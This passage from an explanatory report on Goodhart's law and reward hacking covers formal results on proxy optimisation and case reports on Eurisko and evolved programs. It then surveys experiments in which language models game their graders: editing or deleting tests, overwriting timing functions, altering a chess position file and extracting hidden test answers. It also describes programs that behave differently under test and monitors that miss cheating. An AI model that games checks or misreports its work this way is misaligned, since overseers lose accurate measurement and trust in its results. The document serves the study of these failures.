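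| Versions made | Chance of at least one glitch | Expected winning score | Expected *V* of the winner | Expected *V* with normal errors instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 14.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 21.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The winning score rises with every row of the table, so the company has no sign that anything is wrong. Expected *V* peaks at around 150 versions and drops to about 0.9 at around 2,500. It then slowly recovers, because the company is by then choosing the best of many glitched versions.

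The last column replaces the glitch with ordinary measurement error, normally distributed with variance 1 for every version. Value and error then have equal variance, so on average half of the winning score is value, and *V* keeps rising however many versions the company makes.

Anyone who compared the two scores by average accuracy would choose the wrong one. Across all versions, the glitchy score correlates with *V* at about 0.85, and the noisy score at only 0.71. The glitch is so rare that it has little effect until somebody selects for high scores.

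El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a general version of this contrast for errors that are independent of the goal. If the errors are normal, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, that correlation turns negative, so selecting harder makes things worse. They also suggest a rough rule for thick-tailed errors: if the overall correlation is *ρ*, keeping a smaller fraction than √(*ρ*<sup>−2</sup> − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, this threshold is roughly the top half, and lowering it to the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is very cautious. Its threshold for the glitchy score is the top 63%, yet taking the best of a hundred still works well there.

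### Heavy-tailed errors

*V* recovers in the example because the glitch has a fixed size. With a heavy-tailed error, there is always a bigger error to find. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is enormous, it is usually because one of them is enormous.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write an option's score as *V* + *X*, where *V* is its value and *X* is the error. They work out what happens to the expected *V* of options that score at least *t* as *t* grows. For both results here, they assume that the error is independent of the value.

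- Suppose that *X* is subexponential, a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and that *V* has a finite mean and a tail thinner than *X*'s by a factor of *t<sup>p</sup>* for some *p* above 1. Then expected *V* returns to the average over all options, and the selection has achieved nothing.
- Suppose that the tail of *X* shrinks faster than any exponential, and that *V* has a finite mean and no upper limit. Then expected *V* grows without limit.

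Kwa and colleagues were concerned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models. Trainers fit a reward model to people's judgements of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. They usually add a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's choices have moved from those it made before this training. They hope that a model that stays close to its old behaviour won't find the reward model's mistakes. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can't guarantee this when rewards are heavy-tailed. Some policy can reach any average reward, however high, while keeping the divergence below any limit, however small. It produces an output with a very high reward *x* about one time in *x*, and otherwise behaves as before. If true value, *V*, is light-tailed, such a policy is hardly more useful than the original model.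 Training may never find this policy, though, and the problem disappears if the errors are light-tailed and independent, because expected *V* then grows without limit as trainers weaken the penalty.

When Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of two open reward models, they looked mostly light-tailed. Yet reward models do fail under strong selection. Gao and colleagues had demonstrated this in 2022 by letting a large reward model play the part of human judgement and training smaller ones on its verdicts. They took the best of *n* answers by a smaller model's score, and fitted the larger model's verdict on the winners with a simple curve:

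$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here *R* is the gain in true score, *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to each reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and then falls. Choosing the best of a thousand samples instead of the best of ten only about doubles *d*, from 1.2 to 2.4, so the decline can take many samples to appear. Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and more capable models might do so.

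Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation for the decline is that errors in reward models depend on the value of the answer. They give an example in which the score is exact for very good and very bad options, and has a normal error with variance 4 for middling ones, those with *V* between −1 and 1. No error is heavy-tailed, but almost every extreme score belongs to a middling option, so under extreme selection *V* never gets above 1. (They put the limit at 0. It should be 1, because selection also favours the top of the middling range.)

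*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses errors that are statistically dependent on the goal. If goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, dependence makes no essential difference, and the goal keeps rising as selection strengthens. In the paper's other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Selection then drives the goal to its lowest possible value, which is worse than choosing at random. Oddly, this happens faster when the error's tail is thinner.

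### Proxies that leave something out

Even a score without noise can fail if it omits something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a world with limited resources and several valued attributes, only some of which the proxy counts. One of their examples is a recommendation system whose designers measure advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, but not the diversity of content or the well-being of the community. They prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it would free resources for an attribute the proxy counts.

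*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives a small example of this. Two things matter equally, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. A process that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This is a loss if the world began with 3 of each, but a slight gain if it began with 2 of each.

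Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which maximising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact. Compactness here roughly means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns can produce this. If beauty could fall to −100 in Neth's example, the process would give up 100 units of beauty to gain about 0.07 of happiness, for a total of roughly −96. Without the compactness condition, the guarantee fails.

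Neth finds compactness too weak because it doesn't imply that anything gets worse in the actual world, where the floor may be high enough to prevent it, as in the world that began with 2 of each. He also finds it too strong because it rules out every utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes two other conditions.

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never reaches the best outcome.
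- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

Actual Balance is the more useful condition because we can ask whether a particular case meets it. A hospital that maximises the number of patients it treats probably does, since reducing the quality of care to nothing would be worse than the present situation no matter how many patients it treated. But these results concern only where the process ends up, and Neth acknowledges that they don't establish how soon the harm begins.

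Even a small error in the proxy can be enough to cause gaming. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the proxy is correct except that it also rewards the agent for being in an intermediate state, with a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in a state without these rewards, so it gets more proxy reward on average by staying in the intermediate state forever.

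### Proxies that nobody can game

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is completely safe. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

*J*<sub>1</sub> and *J*<sub>2</sub> are the expected totals that a policy earns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy can never reduce the true reward.

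Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot never chooses rooms at random. But if the robot can toss a coin and clean the attic only on heads, that policy earns 0.5 on average, both on the proxy and in true value. Always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 in true value. The proxy is therefore hackable, because it ranks the coin-toss policy above always cleaning the kitchen, which is worth more to the owner.

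Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the system may use any randomised policy, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rate every policy the same. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy doesn't change this. But for a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists whenever at least two policies on the list differ in what they do.

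Skalse and colleagues admit that this standard is demanding. A dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty, though no robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes. So a hackable proxy may never lead to gaming in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a less demanding definition, where reward hacking means ending up with less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. Guarantees are sometimes possible under this definition, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves one for the corrected rewards that its method produces.

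### Limiting the optimisation

If strong selection causes the problem, weaker selection might avoid it. The company in the example would do well to stop at about 150 versions, but it could only work that out if it knew how common the glitch was. If one version in ten had the glitch, expected *V* would start to fall after about six versions.

The quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation in a more exact way. It starts from a base distribution *γ*, a way of choosing at random that people already trust, such as the range of things a competent employee might do. It ranks the possible actions by score and then picks at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping the relative probabilities that *γ* gives them. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was, so for any cost *c* that is never negative:

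$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

The bound is attractive because nobody has to know what the cost is. Suppose each glitched version also does £1,000 of damage, so that a random choice costs £1 on average. A quantiliser with *q* at 1% picks a glitched version one time in ten and costs £100 on average, which is exactly the bound. Its expected *V* is about 2.4, slightly better than the best of a hundred. With *q* at 0.1%, the whole top fraction consists of glitched versions, so expected *V* is 0 and the average damage is £1,000.

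Whoever sets *q* therefore needs a rough idea of how common the bad options are, and a base distribution in which disasters are very rare. Repetition also weakens the bound. A quantiliser that chooses each of ten steps separately, with *q* at 1%, could make a disastrous sequence up to 100<sup>10</sup> times as likely as under the base distribution.

A satisficer accepts any option that scores above a threshold, and how well this works depends on the threshold. In the example, picking at random among versions that score above 2 gives an expected *V* of about 2.3. With a threshold of 5, nearly every acceptable version is glitched, and expected *V* is close to 0.

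Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out another weakness, which is that a system that only needs a "good enough" result has no reason not to build a maximiser, since a maximiser working on its behalf would very probably reach the threshold. This doesn't mean the system has a reason to build one. The objection is serious, but only for systems broad enough to be able to build a maximiser, which the help-desk program is not. A quantiliser is better protected, because it would build a maximiser at most 1/*q* times as often as its base distribution would.

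People can also limit optimisation by intervening. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly changing the proxy can guarantee improvement, under further assumptions, if the system doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react. Neth objects that choosing each new proxy requires measuring the same features that were too hard to measure in the first place. He suggests stopping the system when things get worse, but this assumes that people can tell when that happens and that the system will let them switch it off.

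Restricting the program also doesn't restrict the process that selects among its copies. The help-desk company compares twenty copies a week, or 1,040 a year. If one copy in a thousand has a glitch like the one in the example, there is about a 65% chance that at least one such copy turns up within the year.

### How often, and how much harm

No theorem can establish how often real scores have errors of the dangerous kind. Kwa and colleagues' samples are direct evidence, but they cover only two fairly small reward models, one of the plots was ambiguous, and the possible outputs, more than 10<sup>2000</sup>, were too many to search in full. El-Mhamdi and Hoang observe that thick tails are common in language, networks and economies, which makes thick-tailed errors plausible but is not a measurement of them. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote faulty rewards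 by hand for nine settings and found gaming in five. Because those rewards were faulty on purpose, five in nine is not an estimate of how often gaming occurs with rewards that people try to get right.

The theorems are even less informative about the size of the harm. In Kwa and colleagues' title, "catastrophic" means that the optimised model is no more useful than the one the trainers started with. For a help desk, that would mean a year of selection had been wasted. The same result might be much worse for a system that controls a power grid, but the difference would come from what people had connected the system to, which none of these mathematical models includes.

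## Case reports: Eurisko and evolved programs

The theorems about selection don't establish that any real program has gone wrong in the way the invented help desk did, but Eurisko did so more than forty years ago. Douglas Lenat, the Stanford University computer scientist who wrote it, published the details. He conceived the program in 1976 to discover new concepts and heuristics. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes its work in eight subjects, including number theory, microchip design and a game of space warfare, so it was much broader than the help-desk program. But its behaviour came from hundreds of rules of thumb, and nothing in it searched for the best means to a single goal.

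### How Eurisko worked

Eurisko stored each concept as a unit, a record with named slots. The unit for an energy gun, one of the weapons in the space game, had slots for the kind of thing the gun was, who had created the record and how easily the gun hit its target. A slot called Worth held a number from 0 to 1,000. The energy gun's Worth started at 500 and fell to 100 because simulated battles showed that a player could buy enough armour to make a ship immune to the gun.

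Eurisko kept lists of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept. It took the highest-rated task, collected the heuristics that might help, ran them, and revised its records of what had worked. Other things being equal, it preferred heuristics with a higher Worth.

Eurisko also represented heuristics as units, so one heuristic could alter another, or itself. One heuristic, H13, recommended making specialised versions of anything that was only occasionally useful. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) describes Eurisko applying H13 to itself. Lenat then restarted Eurisko with four heuristics that it had created and rated highly in the first run, to see whether they would make the process less wasteful.

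| New versions of H13 | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly useful | 2 | 2 |
| Different in appearance only | 4 | 4 |
| Narrower, but with the same effect | 180 | 9 |
| So narrow that they would never apply | 107 | 20 |
| Harmful | 5 | 4 |

The four heuristics removed nearly 90% of the useless versions but only one of the five harmful ones. Lenat had to write more rules by hand to remove the rest.

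### A rule that took credit

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat examined it with some excitement and at first couldn't understand what it did so well. Eventually he found that whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This is pure gaming, because a rule's Worth was a proxy for how much it helped discovery, and H59 raised its Worth without helping at all. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, a profile based on an interview with Lenat, says that the heuristic had in effect learned to cheat. That suggests more than happened, since H59 contained no idea of cheating or of anyone to cheat. Eurisko made new rules by altering and combining old ones, and its scoring favoured those that collected credit.

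Lenat had described what seems to be the same rule a year earlier. In that account, the rule ran just before the program assigned credit and blame, looked through the new concepts and added its name to the valuable ones. Lenat remarked that nothing was wrong with this policy except that it didn't lead to better results in the long run.

Lenat caught H59 because its score of 999 was so high and because he could read the rule. A heuristic that took a little undeserved credit and ended up at 600 might have lasted much longer. Preventing the trick was harder than spotting it, because Eurisko's rules had access to all of its code, including any safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the system couldn't modify, though he gives no details of how well this worked. Eurisko didn't have to be clever to need this protection, because its rules could write to the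 code that scored them, much as the help-desk program could write to its settings file.

### Rules that changed the program

During what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced the heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. That heuristic was itself machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first Eurisko deleted, which ended the problem.

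Eurisko was rewriting its rules with no sense of self-preservation. An agent of the kind Omohundro describes would have protected itself, since it could hardly delete the others after deleting itself. Eurisko's rule did not exempt itself, so the episode was harmless. But Lenat says the order of deletion was luck, and a different order could have erased every heuristic the program had found. Even then, he would have lost only some research, which he could probably have restored from a copy.

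When a user asked Eurisko for something, the program added the request to its task list with a very high priority, but another task could still outrank it. It handled interruptions promptly only because some of its rules made it do so, and Lenat notes that this behaviour was "not built in to the system in any way". Whether Eurisko gave way to its user therefore depended on rules that it could alter. Lenat doesn't report that any rule ever weakened this behaviour, and presumably he could always have switched the computer off.

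These stories can make Eurisko seem more capable than it was. Lenat had stored the program's control code, which determined what it did next, in a form it could edit, hoping it would improve that code. Every attempt produced bugs, which he blamed partly on the program's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works.

Eurisko did slightly better with smaller edits. Lisp, the language Lenat used, has two tests for whether things are the same. EQUAL compares their contents, while EQ is faster but stricter. Eurisko replaced one with the other in parts of its own code, which occasionally helped but usually did nothing or broke something. Once it had identified atoms, a basic class of Lisp objects, it could wreck the software it was running in by overwriting them, and Lenat found this hard to prevent. On long runs it also created heuristics that triggered themselves in an endless loop. These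 failures came from bad programming combined with too much access, and they are a poor guide to present-day agents, which edit code far more competently.

### The fleet tournaments

Eurisko became famous for playing in the Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments of the science-fiction game Traveller, in which each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of warships. A ship had about 50 parameters, a fleet could have up to 100 ships, and the rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Lenat typed in 146 units describing the game. Eurisko then simulated battles between fleets, compared each winner with the loser and turned the differences into design rules. This took about 1,300 hours of computing.

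Lenat gave Eurisko a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer analysis that a fleet of about twenty giant ships was best, and most entrants built something similar. Eurisko ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with large numbers of small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire sank about 15 of Eurisko's ships and 5 of the enemy's 20. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the enemy had 1. The fleet won the 1981 tournament in San Mateo, California, and several opponents resigned almost immediately.

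Some of Eurisko's discoveries had nothing to do with warfare. In the game, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and put 101 people aboard. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough, whereas a ship with only 99 would have been left with 10. The two extra people protected the ship against only one hit, because a second would have reduced the crew from 100 to 10.

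This trick may not have mattered much in the tournament. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a hobbyist's post by collins355, lists the ships and gives a crew of 131 for the 75 that made up most of the fleet. None of the listed crew figures is 101.

Another loophole did decide a match. In one simulation, the last survivor of a fleet was a tiny unarmoured lifeboat that was too agile to hit. Eurisko therefore included a ship of this kind in its fleet, along with an otherwise useless ship for destroying any that an enemy might have. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that whenever his own fleet was losing, he could leave the unhittable ship in the front line, withdraw the others for repair and effectively restart the battle. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

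Whether this was gaming depends on what one thinks the score was for. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and his program helped him do so. The organisers seem to have wanted a contest in designing plausible fleets, and they were annoyed enough to change the rules. H59 is a clearer case of gaming because it defeated the purpose of the person who set the score.

Lenat explained that Eurisko found the loopholes because it had no common sense, and therefore few preconceptions about what a good fleet should look like. Human designers applied analogues of real-life rules, which gave them reasonable fleets. Eurisko's lack of understanding helped it find designs that the game's creators had never considered. This counts against the assumption that less understanding means less trouble, which critics rely on when they say that real systems understand too little to be dangerous. However, Eurisko could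 find these designs only because it could test them in thousands of simulated battles, where failure did no harm.

### When heuristics stop working

New rules for the 1982 tournament made most of the winning fleet's unusual features useless. For example, they banned repairs, so the unhittable ship lost nearly all its value. Lenat had by then written a general account of why heuristics stop working when conditions change. He imagines a function that measures how appropriate an action is in a given situation. A heuristic records that some action would have worked before. Anyone who relies on it assumes that the function changes little when the situation changes a little, and that it doesn't change over time. Lenat thinks that neither assumption is strictly true but that it is often useful to act as if both were.

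- Observability: people or programs can gather data about what works. Otherwise they can't form heuristics or evaluate them.
- Continuity: the environment doesn't change abruptly. If it does, a heuristic may never be valid.
- Stability: gradual changes aren't too rapid. If they are, a heuristic may become useless, or worse, before it has been any help.

Lenat also sketches how useful a typical heuristic is across different tasks. It helps within some range of tasks, does harm just outside that range, and has no effect much further away, where nobody applies it because it never seems relevant. For example, drawing a diagram is an excellent way to judge a conjecture in plane geometry, but it often misleads in real analysis, because people draw smooth curves even when the conjecture doesn't say that the curve is smooth. Lenat stresses that these sketches are a metaphor, not measurements. If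 they are roughly right, heuristics are most likely to do harm in unfamiliar situations that still resemble familiar ones.

Lenat's earlier program AM, which explored mathematics, shows that a program can change the conditions it works under. AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and heuristics suited to them. Of the first 200 concepts it defined, 125 (62.5%) were worthwhile, but of the next 300, only 29 were. By then AM had moved into number theory, where its heuristics worked poorly, and it could not make new ones. The program's own discoveries caused this drift; nobody had altered the program or its task. When Lenat added one new heuristic by hand, the rate of worthwhile concepts rose from 9% to 11%.

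Eurisko adapted better to the 1982 tournament. Many of its specific designs were now illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics still held. One of them recommended nearly extreme solutions. Using these heuristics, it produced a new fleet, mostly of very fast ships with no armour, and won again. According to Johnson, the organisers announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament. Lenat told him that a week wouldn't have been enough in the first year.

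This is evidence that a system built on heuristics need not fail when conditions change. But the organisers had published the new rules, so Lenat knew that the old fleet was obsolete and could test a new one in simulation before competing. The help-desk company, by contrast, had no reason to think that a new billing system would make its program's standard answer useless.

### How much of it was Lenat

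Every morning, Lenat went through Eurisko's overnight results, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first tournament victory and the program 40%, and insisted that neither could have won alone.

Even 40% may be generous. Lenat says that most of the battles were tactically trivial and that the design of the fleets decided them, so a simple program that simulated enough battles might have done well too. A fleet similar to Eurisko's, though less extreme, took second place in 1981. If its owner designed it without such a program, the basic idea was within reach of a human player. The title is also less grand than it sounds. Lenat wrote that the win made Eurisko the ranking player in the United States, but *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's blog post, records three separate tournaments that year, with three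 winners and no play-off. (The post still expects that Eurisko's fleet would have beaten the other two.)

Nobody could check any of this for decades, because Lenat never released the program. The source code turned up in a Stanford archive after his death, and according to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, someone has since run Eurisko almost unchanged in a modern version of its old software environment. *Eurisko lives*, a discussion on a Traveller forum, says that the people working on it had promised to release the game material later. Running the code might show whether something like H59 appears again, but it couldn't reproduce Lenat's judgement each morning about what to keep.

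The computer scientist Tom Dietterich made a related complaint about AM, calling it a success for its interesting behaviour but a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain when it worked and when it didn't. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, is a little kinder, noting that researchers usually abandoned AI projects after a handful of examples and that Lenat was unusual in going back to explain AM's problems and try to fix them.

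These doubts seriously weaken the claim that Eurisko was a brilliant strategist, but they weaken the evidence that it went wrong much less. Lenat had no obvious motive to invent H59, which made a program he was promoting look bad. If he did most of the selecting himself, Eurisko was even more like the help-desk program, whose owner also chose what to keep. Still, the evidence is one man's account of a few incidents in one program.

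### Evolved programs

Similar incidents have occurred in digital evolution, where a computer copies programs or simulated creatures with random changes, keeps those that score well and repeats the process for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects such stories from the researchers involved. Many independent groups contributed, so the pattern doesn't depend on one person's account. The collection doesn't show how common gaming is, because researchers remember and report surprising runs but not ordinary ones. It also leaves out gaming that nobody noticed, so it could make gaming look either more or less common than it is.

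Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, tried to evolve simulated creatures made of blocks that could move over land. He scored each creature by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel further, instead of legs that walked. The score was accurate, since a falling tower does move fast for a few seconds, but it measured the wrong thing. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to settle, and to fall if it was going to, before the measurement began.

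GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, came closer to rewriting the rules. In one experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched correct answers stored in files. After some generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, although they were still plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and with nothing left to compare, the test gave full marks to it and all the others. In another experiment, the test checked whether a program's output was in the right order, and GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list, in which nothing is out of order. The researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the scores and forbidding some kinds of behaviour.

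The hardest case to repair was an experiment by Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in populations of small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The copying rate in the main population stayed level for a while but then began to rise.

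The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs but to copy quickly in the main environment. Ofria changed the test so that its inputs varied as they did in the main environment, but the programs then evolved to randomly vary whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still copy faster afterwards. Selection produced this behaviour even though none of the programs had any representation of Ofria or of what he was trying to prevent. People who fear that AI systems will behave well only under test usually imagine a system that understands it is being tested, which these programs did not.

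Ofria finally stopped relying on the separate test. Instead, he tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and removed any program that became faster than its ancestors. That worked, but he had to monitor every program as it ran and be able to delete it at once.

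## Experiments on gaming by trained models

Ofria selected among programs by deleting some and letting others copy themselves. Developers of language models often select through reinforcement learning, in which they give a model tasks, score its attempts, and adjust the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This process can produce gaming without the model planning it.

### How a lucky shortcut takes over

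Suppose a model writes programs and an automatic test scores them. Its honest attempts pass 20% of the time. One attempt in a hundred happens to contain a shortcut, such as code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers, and the shortcut always passes. In the simplest kind of training, the developers keep the attempts that passed and train the model to produce more like them. If a share *p* of attempts use the shortcut, the share in the next round is

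$$p' = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,h}$$

where *a* is the chance that the shortcut passes and *h* is the chance that an honest attempt does. Starting from 1%, the shortcut's share rises to 5%, 20%, 56% and 86% over four rounds. (Honest work never improves in this example, though in real training it would.) If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, the shortcut would need 44 rounds to reach half of all attempts. So a shortcut spreads fastest on tasks where honest work usually fails, and one that the model never stumbles on can't spread at all.

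In practice, developers use more gradual methods. A common one still favours the shortcut. It compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same task, then makes the better ones slightly more likely.

A model's first shortcuts can come from the examples it imitates before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and Khan (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that the model learned gaming when as little as 1% of those examples contained it, and gamed again during later reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour and spread it to other kinds of task.

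In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to maximise its score in a boat-racing video game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent sped in circles to hit the same targets repeatedly and didn't finish the race. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for a research institute that campaigns against building superhuman AI, describes a more recent case. OpenAI wanted to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona and built a reward model to score answers for it. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the model trained with it learned to mention them. OpenAI then trained new models on that model's answers, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

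### Timers, impossible tests and chess

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do, came across gaming while evaluating OpenAI's o3 before its release in 2025. The model gamed about 1–2% of test cases, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In one timed test, o3 overwrote the functions that Python uses to tell the time, so that the scoring code recorded an artificially short run time.

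The rate of reward hacking varied widely between tasks. In one set of runs in METR's 2025 study, it was 80%. METR then varied the instructions, and Rogero reproduces the results. The rate was still 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when the instructions asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended. It was 70% with each of two other additions, one of them a plea that the work would help Alzheimer's research. All five rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be if METR had run each version 20 times. With so few runs, none of these differences would be reliable, but 20 runs would be enough to reveal a large drop, and none appeared.

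*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tasks that no honest program can pass, which avoids the usual need to decide case by case whether a model has gamed a test. Zhong and colleagues took ordinary coding tasks and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, a function that should return 2 for a certain input would pass only if it returned 3. In other tasks, the altered tests required both answers for the same input. The researchers told the models to follow the written instructions, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests, so any pass counted as cheating.

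One set contained 103 short programming problems, and another contained 349 repairs to real software projects. Each task had two versions, one with a single altered test answer and one with contradictory tests. Zhong and colleagues discarded any repair task whose tests could still be passed by the original correct fix or by changing nothing. They tested eight models. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repairs with a single altered answer and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only three (2.9%) of the short problems with a single altered answer, though it also had fewer tools there.

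Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. When one test needed a value to match two different pieces of text, GPT-5 defined a new kind of value that counted as equal to any text. In a less blatant case, Claude Opus 4.1 gave "backward compatibility" as its reason for doing what a faulty test required, and Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

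In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, told language models to win against a much stronger chess program and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. Some models altered the file that recorded the position of the pieces. This is weaker evidence of disobedience than ImpossibleBench, because the instruction to win left the rules of chess implicit, whereas the instructions in ImpossibleBench explicitly forbade changing the tests.

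### Measuring a model that cheats

By June 2026, gaming was common enough to make one measurement unreliable. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. METR counted exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallowed as cheating. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed parts of the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

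| How METR scores the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally scores cheating as failure. This may underestimate Sol's abilities, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. But the method also depends on catching the cheating, since any that METR missed would count as success and raise the estimate. Automatic monitors can miss a lot of it. When Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to look for cheating in ImpossibleBench, the models caught 86–89% of it on the short problems, but only 42–65% on the repairs. METR doesn't treat any of its three estimates as a robust measure of Sol's abilities.

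OpenAI had the legal right to review METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. Sol's open cheating somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less cheating, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

Other 2026 tests also found evidence of gaming. Rogero reports that METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 attempt to game about 80% of its runs on an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. The software company Cursor used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another coding benchmark. According to the audit, Opus 4.8 looked up a known solution in 63% of its successful attempts instead of working one out. It isn't clear that more capable models game more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models, and Zhong and colleagues found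 the same, except among Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models gamed less often.

### Habit or calculation

A model that games tasks out of habit repeats what was rewarded in training, whether or not it makes sense in the new situation. A model that works out how to raise its score should find tricks suited to the current task, and should change its behaviour if it gets evidence that the grader rewards something different. The difference matters because developers can remove a known habit by fixing the training tasks that rewarded it, while the second kind of model can also exploit flaws nobody has found yet.

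Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, provide some of the better evidence that gaming is a learned habit. They trained OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded gaming. Its cheating rate then rose from 3% to 38% on a version of ImpossibleBench's short problems, which weren't part of the training. The rate rose only slightly on the repair tasks and on written tasks unrelated to code. The cheating had spread beyond the training environments, but the model had hardly learned to pursue high scores in general.

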